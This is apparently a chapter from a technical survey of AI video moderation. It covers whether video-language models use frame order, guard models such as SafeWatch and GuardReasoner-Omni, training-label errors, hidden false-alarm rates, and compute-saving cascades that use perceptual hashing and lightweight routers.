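A sequence-level guard can catch order-dependent harm only if its underlying video-language model uses the order of the frames. A common test is to shuffle the frames and see whether the model's accuracy falls. Shuffling made little difference in *ViSTR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on moving scenes. Compared with seeing only the last frame, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.3% from several frames in order and 0.2% from the same frames shuffled. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL's score on one set of clips rose slightly after shuffling, from 0.551 to 0.554. The paper presents this as definitive evidence that the model treats a video as an unordered bag of frames.

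That conclusion is too strong, and *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (Sadhu and Cooper, 2026) explains why. Shuffled frames keep their objects and physical clues. If the woman on the jetty is dry in frame B, she hasn't been in the water yet, wherever that frame is placed. Many questions also don't depend on order. In Sadhu and Cooper's tests of four open models, before and after further training, the confidence interval for the advantage of ordered frames included zero in 38 of 41 cases. But the typical interval was 10 points wide, so the tests could have missed a useful amount of order sensitivity. The emotion study's better argument is that specialised emotion-recognition models lost a great deal of accuracy on shuffled clips. Order therefore carried usable information, unless the unfamiliar input confused those models.

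Tests are more informative when only timing can decide the answer. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 pairs of short videos that show the same things but differ in timing. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions whose answers differ between the videos, and a model gets credit for a pair only if all four answers are right. Guessing would succeed on 6% of pairs. People succeeded on 98.2%, Gemini 3 Pro on 48.2% and GPT-5 on 46.3%.

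When Li and colleagues shuffled GPT-5's frames, its score fell to 3.0%. GPT-5 clearly uses order, but even with the frames in order it fails on more than half of the pairs. Both models did worst at judging how an event unfolds, including its speed and force, where GPT-5 scored 32% and Gemini 3 Pro 37%. A moderator needs to judge speed and force to tell a pat from a slap. Sampling five frames per second instead of one raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 56.2%, but at ten frames per second it fell to 49.7%.

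The direction of time seems even harder for models to judge. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) asked models whether three-second clips ran forward or backward. People were right 89.2% of the time, though the researchers had chosen the clips partly because people agreed about them. Most models scored near 50%, and the best result, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 61.1%. GPT-4o answered "forward" for 87% of the clips, although half ran backward. Giving GPT-4.1 all 30 frames per second instead of two raised its accuracy only from 57.3% to 60.6%, so sparse sampling can't explain the failure. Newer models may do better.

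A bias towards the expected version of events would explain much of this. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*, asked three older commercial models to list the events in instructional videos in order, then rearranged the events and asked again. GPT-4o's accuracy on one set fell from 41% to 2%. When rearranging turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the models repeated their original answer in 78% to 93% of cases, giving the usual order of the steps instead of the order in the video.

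The same models did much better when the actions had no usual order. In videos that joined four unrelated actions, GPT-4o listed all four correctly 80% of the time, close to the human rate of 85%. With eight actions, its rate fell to 52%, compared with 80% for people. This suggests that a guard may follow a sequence of distinct events quite well but miss a familiar scene that turns harmful, because it reports the familiar version.

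*ChronoPhyBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a newer model, put three shuffled frames in the right order 72% of the time and four frames 40.5% of the time, compared with about 17% and 4% by chance. But knowledge of how events usually unfold helps a model sort frames. A guard already receives its frames in order and has to detect when events unfold in an unusual way.

Frame order also matters less than whether the model sees the event at all. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark on brief events, shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of three recent open models by 2.4 to 7.9 points. Removing the frames that showed the decisive event lowered it by 7.7 to 15 points, on a smaller set of questions. Even a guard that tracks order perfectly therefore needs to sample enough frames to include the harmful event.

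### Whether training can improve it

Some models compute the order information but fail to use it in the answer. Luan and colleagues studied clips of objects that speed up or slow down, a change that no single frame can show. A simple classifier using the internal values of Qwen3.5-9B could tell the two apart with 84% accuracy, but the model itself was right 52% of the time when made to choose between them. This resembles suppression, except that the information is lost inside the language model rather than in the visual pathway.

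Training on 4,000 synthetic clips raised the model's accuracy on that choice to 90%. Luan and colleagues designed the clips so that the unordered frames would contain as little information as possible about the right answer. For example, a clip of a ball speeding up has a reversed counterpart in which the ball slows down. Across four motion benchmarks, the training raised the average accuracy of three models by 4.9 to 7.6 points, although scores on one benchmark fell slightly. Training on the same clips with their frames shuffled changed the average by less than a point, so most of the gain came from frame order.

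Teaching models to label clips as forward or backward worked poorly. In Luan and colleagues' comparison, it added at most 0.2 points, and Matta and colleagues found that two Qwen models stayed near chance after as many as 5,000 examples. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) had more success rewarding models for interpreting a video differently when it runs backward. The largest gain they report on their own benchmark is more than 20%.

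These studies used everyday or synthetic clips, so they don't show that the gains extend to recognising harm. A guard's developer could apply the same principle by training and testing on pairs of videos that have the same frames in a different order and opposite labels, like the push and the rescue. Sadhu and Cooper recommend such tests for any application that depends on event order, and add that both versions should show plausible events. Otherwise a guard could pass by learning to spot videos that look scrambled.

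## Guard models that read a whole clip

Most sequence-level guards are video-language models retrained for moderation. They receive frames in order, usually with a written safety policy, and return a verdict, an explanation and often the category of harm. As with the image guard SAFEVISION, an operator can change the rules by editing the policy, and a reviewer can read the explanation before removing a video.

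*SAFEWATCH* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) described one of the first guard models that read a whole clip. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used one guard for text, images, video and sound, and the revised version of *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) covers the same four media. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) aimed for cleaner training data and faster checks, with a fast screen that passes only uncertain videos to a slower model.

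| Guard | Frames per video | Accepts sound | Reads a written policy | Order of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch | One per detected event | No | Yes | Description, verdicts, explanation |
| OmniGuard | Not listed in its training settings | Yes | Yes | Verdict, categories, explanation |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | One per second, up to 128 (in training) | Yes | No | Reasoning, verdict |
| SafeLens | 2 to 20, at most one per second | No | Yes | Reasoning, verdict (uncertain videos only) |

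All four models get on-screen text only as part of the picture, so they can miss a threat in a caption if shrinking the frame makes the text unreadable. In training, GuardReasoner-Omni's frames have at most 50,176 pixels, the area of a 224 × 224 square, which is probably too few to keep small captions readable.

OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni accept sound, but their developers tested video and audio separately or paired each with text, so neither set of tests covers a harmless-looking clip with a threat on the soundtrack. Until someone tests that combination, it is safer to check the soundtrack separately. A transcript alone is not enough because, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues point out, it loses tone of voice and background noise.

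GuardReasoner-Omni's prompt contains no policy, so its standard of harm comes entirely from the labels in its training data. Its developers leave adapting it to different platforms' rules for future work.

### How SafeWatch reads a policy and a clip

SafeWatch first uses a small network, based on the shot-change detector TransNet V2, to divide the video into events that may contain unsafe behaviour, then takes one frame from each event. Chen and colleagues found that using one frame per event gave the best balance between accuracy and computation, but it limits what the guard can learn from the order of frames. If the network treats the scene on the jetty as one event, SafeWatch receives a single frame of it and can't tell the push from the rescue, however well its language model processes sequences.

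The written policy causes problems of its own. Safety guidelines are long, which slows the model down, and a language model that reads six policies one after another may pay more attention to the later ones. SafeWatch deals with both problems by encoding the policies in parallel:

1. It splits the guidelines into one chunk per policy and marks each chunk with special tokens.
2. It lets the tokens of a chunk attend to one another, the request and the video, but not to the other policies.
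3. It gives every chunk the same position labels, so that all policies are equally far from the video and the request.

The order in which an operator lists the policies should then make no difference. The method also reduces computation, because attention compares tokens in pairs. Six policies of 200 tokens each give up to 1,200² = 1.44 million pairs when the model processes them together, and 6 × 200² = 240,000 when it processes them separately.

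Chen and colleagues tested how well SafeWatch copes with policy changes by shuffling and rewording the definitions. Its accuracy was 64.7%, down from about 72% in the main tests, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 43%. SafeWatch is designed to be unaffected by the order of the definitions, so the rewording probably caused most of the drop. An operator who edits a policy should therefore retest the guard. SafeWatch did well on three new policies without retraining, with accuracy of 81.8% on child safety (GPT-4o scored 77.0%), 87.8% on firearms (85.6%) and 78.5% on road accidents (67.3%).

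SafeWatch also discards visual tokens that have little to do with the policies. For policy i and visual token j, it calculates a relevance score

r_ij = (Q_i · K_j) / Σ_k (Q_k · K_j)

where Q_i is the model's vector for the policy, K_j is its vector for the token, and the sum runs over all policies. Suppose a patch showing a knife has a match of 6 with the violence policy, 3 with the policy on illegal activities and 1 with the policy on sexual content. Its relevance scores are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average score over all tokens shows how relevant the video is to each policy and determines how many tokens that policy may keep. Each policy keeps its highest-scoring tokens, and the model drops any token that no policy has kept.

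SafeWatch's base model, InternVL2-8B, uses 256 tokens per frame. A video with ten events therefore starts with 2,560 visual tokens, and pruning 90% of them leaves 256. Chen and colleagues report that this pruning lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Random pruning hurt a comparison model far more, which they take as evidence that the relevance score picks the right tokens. But some of the difference may arise because SafeWatch was trained on pruned input for a whole stage, while the comparison model had no such training. An average over thousands of videos could also hide a larger loss of accuracy on videos where the harm takes up only a few patches.

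SafeWatch averaged 72.6% accuracy across six categories of harm on the real videos in Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, compared with 43.4% for GPT-4o and 29.1% for the untrained base model. SafeWatch took 3.9 seconds per video, about 10% less than the base model's 4.3 seconds.

### Reasoning before or after the verdict

A language model generates its answer token by token, so written reasoning can only affect a verdict that comes after it. SafeWatch describes the video before giving its verdicts, then explains them. Zhu, Wen and colleagues call OmniGuard's method "slow thinking", but they list its output as verdict, categories and then explanation. The explanation therefore justifies a decision the model has already made, and an operator could stop the model after the verdict to save time.

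Learning to write explanations may still improve the verdicts. Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained one version of OmniGuard on labels alone and another on labels with explanations. Adding explanations raised F1 on video from 79.8 to 81.4. On pairs of videos and text requests, training on labels alone made the model less accurate than it was before safety training, while training with explanations made it more accurate.

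GuardReasoner-Omni reasons before it judges a user's request, which may include a video, and an AI system's answer to it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues first trained the model on reasoning written by larger models. They then ran it eight times on each training example and used reinforcement learning on the examples it got right only some of the time.

The reward was 0.5 for each correct verdict, so a perfect answer earned 1. If both verdicts were correct but the answer ran to more than 250 tokens, the model lost

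0.4 × tanh((L − 250) / 250)

where L is the length in tokens. An answer of 500 tokens would lose 0.30 and earn 0.70. There was no penalty for length when a verdict was wrong, so that the model could take as long as it needed on hard cases. In the 7B version, this second stage cut the average answer from 280 tokens to 177, and F1 across all media rose slightly, from 85.4 to 86.4. The researchers didn't include a version without reasoning in this comparison, so it can't show how much the reasoning itself contributes.

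A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. Nahin and colleagues describe a clip of a phone screen with overlaid text that the dataset labels as misinformation. Their model classified the clip as safe when given the frames and a caption for each. When they added the scores of a small classifier, the model changed its verdict to misinformation, and its explanation listed the classifier's score of 0.641 as a reason. A reviewer can't learn from that explanation which claim is supposed to be false.

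### Whole-clip guards against image guards

Zhu, Liu and colleagues compared their guard with image guards that judged 16 evenly spaced frames separately. They counted a clip as flagged if any one of those frames was flagged, which is also the per-frame checker's rule. The table gives F1 scores.

| Guard | UCF-Crime (surveillance) | XD-Violence (violent scenes) | FVC (real and fake news clips) | SafeSora (generated video with text) | VA-SafetyBench (video with text) |
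|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 16 frames | 8.2 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 38.6 | 77.0 |
| SafeQwen2.5-VL 7B, 16 frames | 85.0 | 81.5 | 63.2 | 51.2 | 36.9 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B, 16 frames | 76.1 | 86.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 | 79.5 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B, whole clip | 89.9 | 95.9 | 69.1 | 57.9 | 91.4 |

GuardReasoner-Omni scores highest in every column, but Llama Guard 4's low scores are weak evidence about how well frame-by-frame checking works. Meta built Llama Guard 4 to moderate conversations with AI systems, and footage of a robbery isn't a harmful request. Zhu, Wen and colleagues found the same mismatch with an earlier version, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which classified all their test images as safe. On UCF-Crime, a better-suited image guard that checked one frame at a time scored within five points of the whole-clip guard.

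The whole-clip guard had other advantages. Its training data included videos from the UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and SafeSora collections, and it could use more than 16 frames. On FVC and VA-SafetyBench, which are not among its listed training sources, it beat the best image guard in the table by 6 and 12 points respectively, although the smaller version of GuardReasoner-VL scored 85.6 on VA-SafetyBench, which cuts that lead to 6. These results are good evidence that GuardReasoner-Omni moderates better than the image guards, but not that it gains from reading frames in order. Showing that would require giving the same guard the same frames together, separately and shuffled.

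OmniGuard's published video results don't include image guards. On SafeWatch-Bench, the benchmark released with SafeWatch, the 7B version had an accuracy of 85.7% and an F1 of 90.9, compared with 77.5% and 84.2 for GPT-4o. The 3B version had an accuracy of 82.0% and an F1 of 92.3, which is impossible if both figures describe the same yes-or-no decisions. With 18 errors in 100 videos, F1 can't exceed 90.1, even if the other 82 are all harmful videos correctly flagged. The paper may have calculated the two measures differently, so small gaps in its table are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

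SafeWatch's self-reported accuracy is higher than GuardReasoner-Omni's on UCF-Crime (96.4% against 89.7%) and FVC (79.8% against 57.4%), and slightly lower on XD-Violence. But Chen and colleagues tested SafeWatch on random splits of these datasets, so the two models may not have been tested on the same videos.

### Wrong labels in the training data

SafeWatch-Bench contains about two million videos, too many for people to label. Chen and colleagues had several AI models label them, event by event. One model proposed a label and an explanation, the others agreed or objected, and a stronger model such as GPT-4o decided whether they had reached a consensus. People then checked a sample from each batch and decided whether the models should relabel the batch.

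Nahin and colleagues looked at random examples and found several wrong labels. For instance, a video with unverified medical claims was labeled "safe", and one with nothing sexual in it was labeled "sexual content". They don't estimate how common such errors are. They also report that only 6.5% of the dataset, or about 130,000 videos, is public, so outsiders can't check the rest.

To clean the public part, they used a method called TracIn, which estimates how training on one example affects the model's error on another. For each example, the method takes the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the error changes when the model's weights change. The influence of training example i on validation example j is the product of their gradients:

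I(i, j) = g_i · g_j

If two examples have gradients (2, 1) and (1, 1), their dot product is 3, and a training step on the first example would also reduce the error on the second. If the gradients are (−2, 1) and (1, 1), the dot product is −1, and the step would increase the second example's error. Nahin and colleagues kept a training video only if its average influence was positive on validation videos of the same class and not negative on the validation set as a whole.

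This left 48,337 videos, or 2.4% of the original two million. The filter removed nearly two thirds of the public videos. The researchers acknowledge that it also removes correctly labelled videos that don't help with the validation set, so the share removed doesn't measure how many labels were wrong.

Training on the much smaller filtered dataset raised SafeLens's average accuracy from 73.9% to 76.7% on a test set of generated videos, a useful gain but a small one relative to the amount of data removed. The filter depends on validation labels that also come from SafeWatch-Bench. If those labels contain a systematic error, such as treating a certain kind of dance as sexual content, the filter will tend to keep training videos with the same error. The validation set consists of the benchmark's real videos, so only the generated videos provide an unseen test.

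Wrong labels can do more damage when a guard learns from written reasoning. GuardReasoner-Omni's training data include videos from SafeWatch-Bench. The larger model that wrote the reasoning was given the label in advance and told to support it without mentioning having seen it. A second model checked whether the reasoning supported the label. If a label is wrong, this procedure either fails and drops the video or produces a plausible argument for the wrong answer. OmniGuard's teacher models also received the labels in advance, although OmniGuard wasn't trained on SafeWatch-Bench.

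A guard also learns from its training data what the labellers meant by each category. Training on SafeWatch's data raised the share of generated misinformation videos that Qwen3-VL-2B categorised correctly from 3% to 85%. GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, categorised 16% correctly. The small model probably learned what misinformation tends to look like in this dataset, since it can't have become a better fact-checker than GPT-5.4. Chen and colleagues say that such guards can't verify facts and rely on visual and contextual cues. A platform whose fake videos look different shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

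### How scores hide false alarms

Nahin and colleagues retested the earlier guards with a separate class for safe videos. Chen and colleagues had mixed harmless videos into each harmful category, so a guard could raise its accuracy in a category by marking them safe. SafeWatch's accuracy on generated videos fell from 72.0% in its developers' test to 59.5% in the new one, and its score for illegal activities fell from 76.2% to 23.1%. A harmful video flagged under the wrong category counts as an error here, so these figures understate how many harmful videos the guard would stop.

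The separate class also gives each guard's false alarm rate. The figures below come from 535 generated clips, 145 of them safe.

| Guard | Average accuracy over seven classes | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 9.2% |
| SafeWatch-8B | 59.5% | 9.2% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 47.5% | 14.7% |
| OmniGuard-3B, retrained on SafeWatch data | 67.7% | 64.8% |
| SafeLens | 76.7% | 20.5% |

The retrained OmniGuard-3B has a higher average accuracy than SafeWatch even though it flags almost two thirds of the harmless clips, because six of the seven equally weighted classes in the average are harmful. In the earlier example of 10,000 uploads with 100 harmful videos, SafeLens would flag about 2,030 harmless videos and SafeWatch about 910, at their respective false-positive rates.

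Rates measured on generated clips may not carry over to uploads, but SafeLens again had more false alarms than SafeWatch on the real validation videos (15.4% against 6.5%), where it ran with a different threshold for using its slower model. SafeLens is more accurate on average, but an operator would have to raise its threshold for flagging a video before deploying the model, and would lose some recall.

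F1 can be misleading too, because it doesn't count the harmless videos a guard correctly passes. On the 279 videos of FVC, GuardReasoner-Omni 7B had an F1 of 69.1 but an accuracy of only 57.4%. Together these figures imply 133 correct alarms, 27 correct passes and 119 errors. On the 290 videos of UCF-Crime, its F1 was 89.9, and the same calculation gives 133 correct alarms, 127 correct passes and 30 errors. The standard test split has 140 videos with a crime or accident and 150 without, so the guard missed 7 harmful videos and flagged 23 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 15% that can't be worked out from F1 alone.

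### What the benchmarks test

In these comparisons, UCF-Crime and XD-Violence test only whether a guard can tell harmful videos from safe ones. SafeWatch-Bench also requires the guard to name the category and give an explanation, and it includes borderline videos that people easily recognise as safe but models tend to flag. In the test splits that Nahin and colleagues used, its real videos averaged 60 seconds and its generated ones 6 seconds. At one frame per second, a guard can cover a clip of average length in about 60 frames or fewer, so good results don't show that it would find a brief scene in an hour-long upload.

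*Video-SafetyBench* (2025) contains 2,264 pairs of a generated video and a text request, in 48 categories of harm. Some requests are openly malicious, while others look innocent and become dangerous only in combination with the video. The benchmark is meant to test the model that answers, but Zhu, Wen and colleagues used it to test a guard. They reported only accuracy, as they do for benchmarks that contain only unsafe examples, so the result doesn't measure false alarms.

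According to *HarmVideoBench* (2026), existing tests measure whether a model flags a video but not why, so a model can succeed by relying on superficial cues. The benchmark has 4,137 multiple-choice questions about 1,379 videos, on three levels: what is visible, what it means within the clip, and what it means given outside knowledge. The third level matters for implicit harm, such as a gesture that only members of an extremist group would recognise.

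The developers tested 19 models and built a method that retrieves outside information when a question seems to need it. This raised their base model's average score from 61.7% to 84.4%. They designed the method around the benchmark's three levels, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. A multiple-choice test also includes the right interpretation among the options, while a guard has to come up with it unprompted and then decide whether to act. The score therefore can't replace a false alarm rate on ordinary videos. *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a benchmark for systems that warn of accidents, reports that models raise many false alarms and tend to react to the type of scene instead of what is happening in it.

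None of these benchmarks is built from pairs of clips with the same frames in a different order, so a guard that ignores order could score well. Two results suggest that order has little effect on the scores. SafeWatch did well with one frame per event, which removes almost all the motion within an event. When Zhu, Wen and colleagues left video out of OmniGuard's safety training, its F1 on video fell only from 78.9 to 76.6. Its base model had already learned to process video, but it learned nearly all it needed about harm from text, images and sound. Most of the harmful videos in these tests, such as a robbery or a nude scene, can probably be recognised from their frames in any order.

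## Cheap screens before expensive checks

Large platforms receive too many videos to run a guard like SafeWatch on all of them. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of new videos on high-traffic platforms at hundreds of millions a day. SafeWatch takes 3.9 seconds per video. If each GPU checked one video at a time, every 100 million daily uploads would keep about 4,500 GPUs busy around the clock. Platforms therefore build cascades, which run the most compute-intensive check on only a small share of the videos.

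### What a cascade costs and what it misses

The average cost per video is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive check, and e the escalation rate, which is the share of videos that the cheap check sends on. If the cheap check can only clear videos or send them on, the recall of the whole cascade is

R = r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the share of harmful videos that the cheap check sends on, and r₂ is the share of those that the expensive check catches.

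Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads are harmful. A fast screen takes 0.04 seconds per video and sends 95% of the harmful videos and 5% of the harmless ones to a slow check, which takes 5 seconds and catches 90% of the harmful videos it receives. The slow check receives 95 harmful and 495 harmless videos, an escalation rate of 5.9%. The average time per video falls from 5 seconds to about 0.33, and recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The slow check never receives the five harmful videos that the screen cleared, so improving it cannot raise recall above 95%.

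The 85.5% figure assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If the second check would catch 90% of harmful videos on its own, the recall of the cascade can be anywhere from 85% to 90%. It reaches 90% when the first check misses only videos that the second would also miss. The first check therefore lowers recall less when it fails on the same videos as the second than when it misses videos the second would catch.

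Most of the processing time in this example goes to harmless videos, which make up 495 of the 590 sent on. An operator can loosen the first check until it sends on 99% of the harmful videos. If it then also sends on 20% of the harmless ones, the average processing time per video triples to about 1.1 seconds, while overall recall rises only to 89.1%.

A cascade can also reduce false alarms, because a harmless video is only reported if both checks flag it. If the second check wrongly flags 10% of harmless videos, it flags 990 when it examines all of them and about 50 when it examines only the 495 that the first check flagged. The real number would probably be higher than 50, since harmless videos that one model wrongly flags are likely to be flagged by another.

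### Matching known videos

The screen that takes the least compute checks for videos that moderators have already judged harmful. The platform stores a fingerprint, or hash, of each one and compares the hash of every upload with the collection. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 finds only exact copies, because any change to the file produces a different hash. It misses videos that people re-share with small changes, as happened on a large scale after the Christchurch terror attack in March 2019.

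A perceptual hash describes how a picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) introduced PDQ for photographs and TMK+PDQF for videos, two perceptual hashing tools that the company was already using against harmful content. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry explain how both work in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) and test them on material from Australian police investigations.

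PDQ reduces a picture to a 16 × 16 grid of values and turns each value into a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 if it isn't. Unrelated pictures differ in 128 of the 256 bits on average, and PDQ's developers recommend treating two pictures as a match if they differ in 30 or fewer.

TMK+PDQF converts a video to 15 frames per second, describes each frame with the same kind of grid, and calculates two sets of averages over time. The first is a plain average of all the frames, which doesn't depend on their order. The second is a set of averages in which each frame's weight follows a wave over time, so its contribution depends on when it appears. For example, if three frames have the values 1, 2 and 3 and the weights are 1, 0 and −1, the plain average is 2 whether the video runs forwards or backwards, but the weighted sum is −2 forwards and 2 backwards.

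The comparison is itself a small cascade. The software first compares the plain averages, which take up 1 kilobyte per video. It compares the weighted averages, which take up 256 kilobytes per video, only if the plain averages have a similarity score of at least 0.7 out of a maximum of 1. For a million known videos, the first comparison needs about 1 gigabyte of data instead of more than 250.

In tests on 3,366 videos, Dalins and colleagues found that TMK+PDQF reliably recognised copies with a lower bitrate, half the size or a different file format. It did much worse on copies that had been cropped, watermarked or given a five-second opening title screen, even though adding the title screen left all the original footage in place. The results are more credible because the testers worked for the Australian Federal Police and Monash University and had no part in developing the tool.

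A related tool, vPDQ, is better at finding a known clip inside a longer video. According to its PyPI documentation, it computes a PDQ hash for each sampled frame, for example one per second, and counts how many of the known video's frames also appear in the upload. The documentation's example settings require 80% of the known video's frames to appear and allow any amount of other material in the upload. A known 30-second clip inside a ten-minute upload would therefore match, even though it is only 5% of the upload.

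vPDQ ignores the order of the frames, so it would treat the push and the rescue on the jetty as the same video. For finding known footage this is mostly an advantage, because rearranging the footage doesn't hide it. The disadvantage is cost. Comparing a two-minute upload with 100,000 known videos of the same length, at one frame per second, takes 120 × 120 × 100,000 = 1.44 billion comparisons of hashes. TMK+PDQF needs at most 100,000 comparisons in its initial step. An index can narrow down the candidates for vPDQ, but the documentation warns that this may discard videos that would have matched.

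All of these tools recognise only footage whose hashes are already stored, so they can't detect new material. A new recording of an assault will usually be about as far from every stored hash as a holiday video is. But a platform can block uploads that match and send everything else to the next check. Fingerprint matching then can't lower the cascade's recall, because it never clears a video.

### Sending on videos that look suspicious

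A platform can also search for videos that resemble known harmful ones in content. Wang and colleagues use this method for the router, the lightweight first check in TikTok's cascade. The router turns each new video into a vector and compares it with the vectors of "seed videos", which represent different kinds of risky content. A clustering algorithm picks some of the seeds and human annotators pick others. When a new kind of harmful video appears, moderators can add an example to the seeds without retraining the router. Until they do, the router may not pass such videos on to the next check because they don't resemble any of the seeds.

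The expensive check is a version of the open model LLaVA that has to answer "yes" or "no" to questions about whether a video breaks the rules. Before choosing a word, a language model gives each possible word a score. Wang and colleagues convert the scores for the two answers, ℓ_Y and ℓ_N, into a probability:

p = e^ℓ_Y / (e^ℓ_Y + e^ℓ_N)

Scores of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no" give "yes" a probability of 0.73. The operator can set a threshold on this probability, as with any other classifier, and the model only has to generate one token.

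On 50,000 videos, the best version had an F1 of 61.3, compared with 36.8 for a conventional video classifier. The paper's advertised improvement of 66.5% is the relative difference between these scores. All 50,000 videos were ones that the router had sent on, so the score reflects how well the large model sorts suspicious videos but not how many harmful videos the router discarded.

In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the number of videos on which the system acted automatically rose by an average of 41%, with increases ranging from 22% to 66% across the kinds. The paper also reports a 19% improvement in precision, the share of flagged videos that are harmful. Together these figures suggest that the system catches more harmful videos than before, but they don't show what share of all harmful videos it catches. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router may miss some.

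Measuring that risk takes a lot of human work. Suppose 1% of uploads are harmful and the router misses 5% of them. If it discards 97.5% of all videos, the share Wang and colleagues report, it would discard 9,750 out of 10,000 uploads, including 5 harmful ones. Reviewers would have to watch about 2,000 discarded videos to find one miss, and hundreds of thousands to estimate the miss rate with any precision.

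Wang and colleagues report that the cascade uses 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on every video. But 2.5% of videos reach that model, so by the formula for a cascade's total computation, the figure should be at least 2.5% even if the router used none. The lower figure can be right only if the videos sent on take less computation than average or if the comparison counts something else. The saving is very large in either case, but nobody outside the company can check the exact figure.

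### Sending on videos that the cheap check is unsure about

A cheap check can also settle the easy cases in both directions and send on the doubtful ones. Its confident alarms then count towards recall, so the formula becomes

R = a + u × r₂

where a is the share of harmful videos that the cheap check confidently flags, u is the share it sends on, and r₂ is again the share of those that the expensive check catches. If the cheap check confidently flags 60 of 100 harmful videos, sends on 32 and confidently clears 8, and the expensive check catches 90% of the 32, recall is about 89%. The eight confident mistakes are lost for good.

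ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has described a system of this kind. Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *COEF-VQ*, measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability that the small model gives to class i. With two classes and logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 when the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, and close to 0 when it is nearly certain. A threshold of 0.6 sends on videos with a harm score between about 0.15 and 0.85. If the small model gives a harmful video a score of 0.02, the large model never sees it.

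The best-known result is for unoriginal content, meaning videos copied from elsewhere. Sending 16.7% of videos to the large model gave 87.3% recall, compared with 87.8% for sending all of them, at 70% precision (70% of alarms were correct). For inappropriate videos, the same entropy threshold sent on only 5.2%, so an operator can't reuse one task's threshold for another. The table gives the recall on inappropriate videos at three levels of precision.

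| Share sent to the large model | Recall at 50% precision | Recall at 70% precision | Recall at 80% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (small model alone) | 75.6% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| 0.8% | 79.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| 2.2% | 81.7% | 65.2% | 43.9% |
| 5.2% | 81.5% | 62.6% | 52.0% |
| All | 81.1% | 62.2% | 53.1% |

At 50% or 70% precision, sending 2.2% of videos to the large model worked slightly better than sending all of them. At 80% precision, it preserved hardly any of the large model's advantage, probably because the small model's most confident alarms include some mistakes, and the cascade never sends these to the large model. An operator who needs few false alarms therefore has to escalate more videos or also escalate the confident alarms.

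Dong and colleagues tested the system on the live platform for ten days, with a tenth of the traffic in each of two groups. The cascade used at most 5% of the GPUs that the large model would have needed to check every video, and it reduced the share of views that went to inappropriate videos by 9.9% compared with the small model alone. This measures what viewers saw, since the recommendation system shows flagged videos to fewer people. People labelled samples of videos to calculate the rate, so it should include harmful videos that the small model missed. This is better evidence about missed harm than Filter-And-Refine's offline test, but the company produced the figure itself, using private data and its own definition of inappropriate.

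Dong and colleagues also suggest using view counts to decide which videos to escalate. This makes sense because a mistake about a popular video affects more people. A platform could let the initial screen decide about a new upload, then run the more intensive check once the video reaches a certain number of views.

### How SafeLens divides the work

SafeLens, the guard that Nahin and colleagues trained on their filtered version of SafeWatch's data, saves time by writing as little as possible. Its cheap and expensive checks use the same model, Qwen3-VL-2B, in different ways:

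1. The model reads the policy and 2 to 20 frames of the video, without generating any text.
2. A probe, a small classifier, takes the model's internal values for the last 100 tokens and gives a probability for each of seven classes, six harmful and one safe.
3. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, SafeLens returns that class and stops.
4. Otherwise, a captioning model describes each frame. The main model receives the captions and the probe's probabilities along with the video, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict.

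On one of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, reading the video and running the probe takes about 0.04 seconds. Captioning adds 0.55 seconds, and writing the reasoning and verdict adds 4.45. SafeLens averaged 1.76 seconds per video on the generated test clips, which implies that it sent about 34% of them on to the slower steps. That is close to the 32.6% it sent on among the real validation videos.

The probe correctly labeled 94.9% of the validation videos it settled. The other 5.1%, about 3.4% of all the videos, kept their wrong labels because they never reached the reasoning step. Some of these were harmful videos placed in the wrong harmful category, which matters less than labeling them safe. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 let the probe settle 92.6% of the videos and cut the average time to 0.41 seconds, while the whole system's accuracy stayed around 82 to 83%.

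The time saved may overstate the saving for a platform. At the 0.6 threshold, SafeLens used about 10.5 trillion calculations per video, compared with 16.6 trillion when it wrote out its reasoning for every video. It saved more than 90% of the time but only 37% of the calculations, because most of them go into reading the video, which SafeLens always has to do. Writing is slow because the model generates tokens one by one, which makes poor use of a GPU that handles a single video. A platform that processes many videos together would use the GPU better, so its saving is probably between the two figures.

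SafeLens was more accurate on the generated clips than SafeWatch, GPT-5.4, OmniGuard and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its average accuracy was 76.7%, against 58.9% for Gemini. SafeLens also needed the least computation of the open models compared. The paper says GPT-5.4 and Gemini need more computation than SafeLens, but acknowledges that outsiders can't measure how much closed models use.

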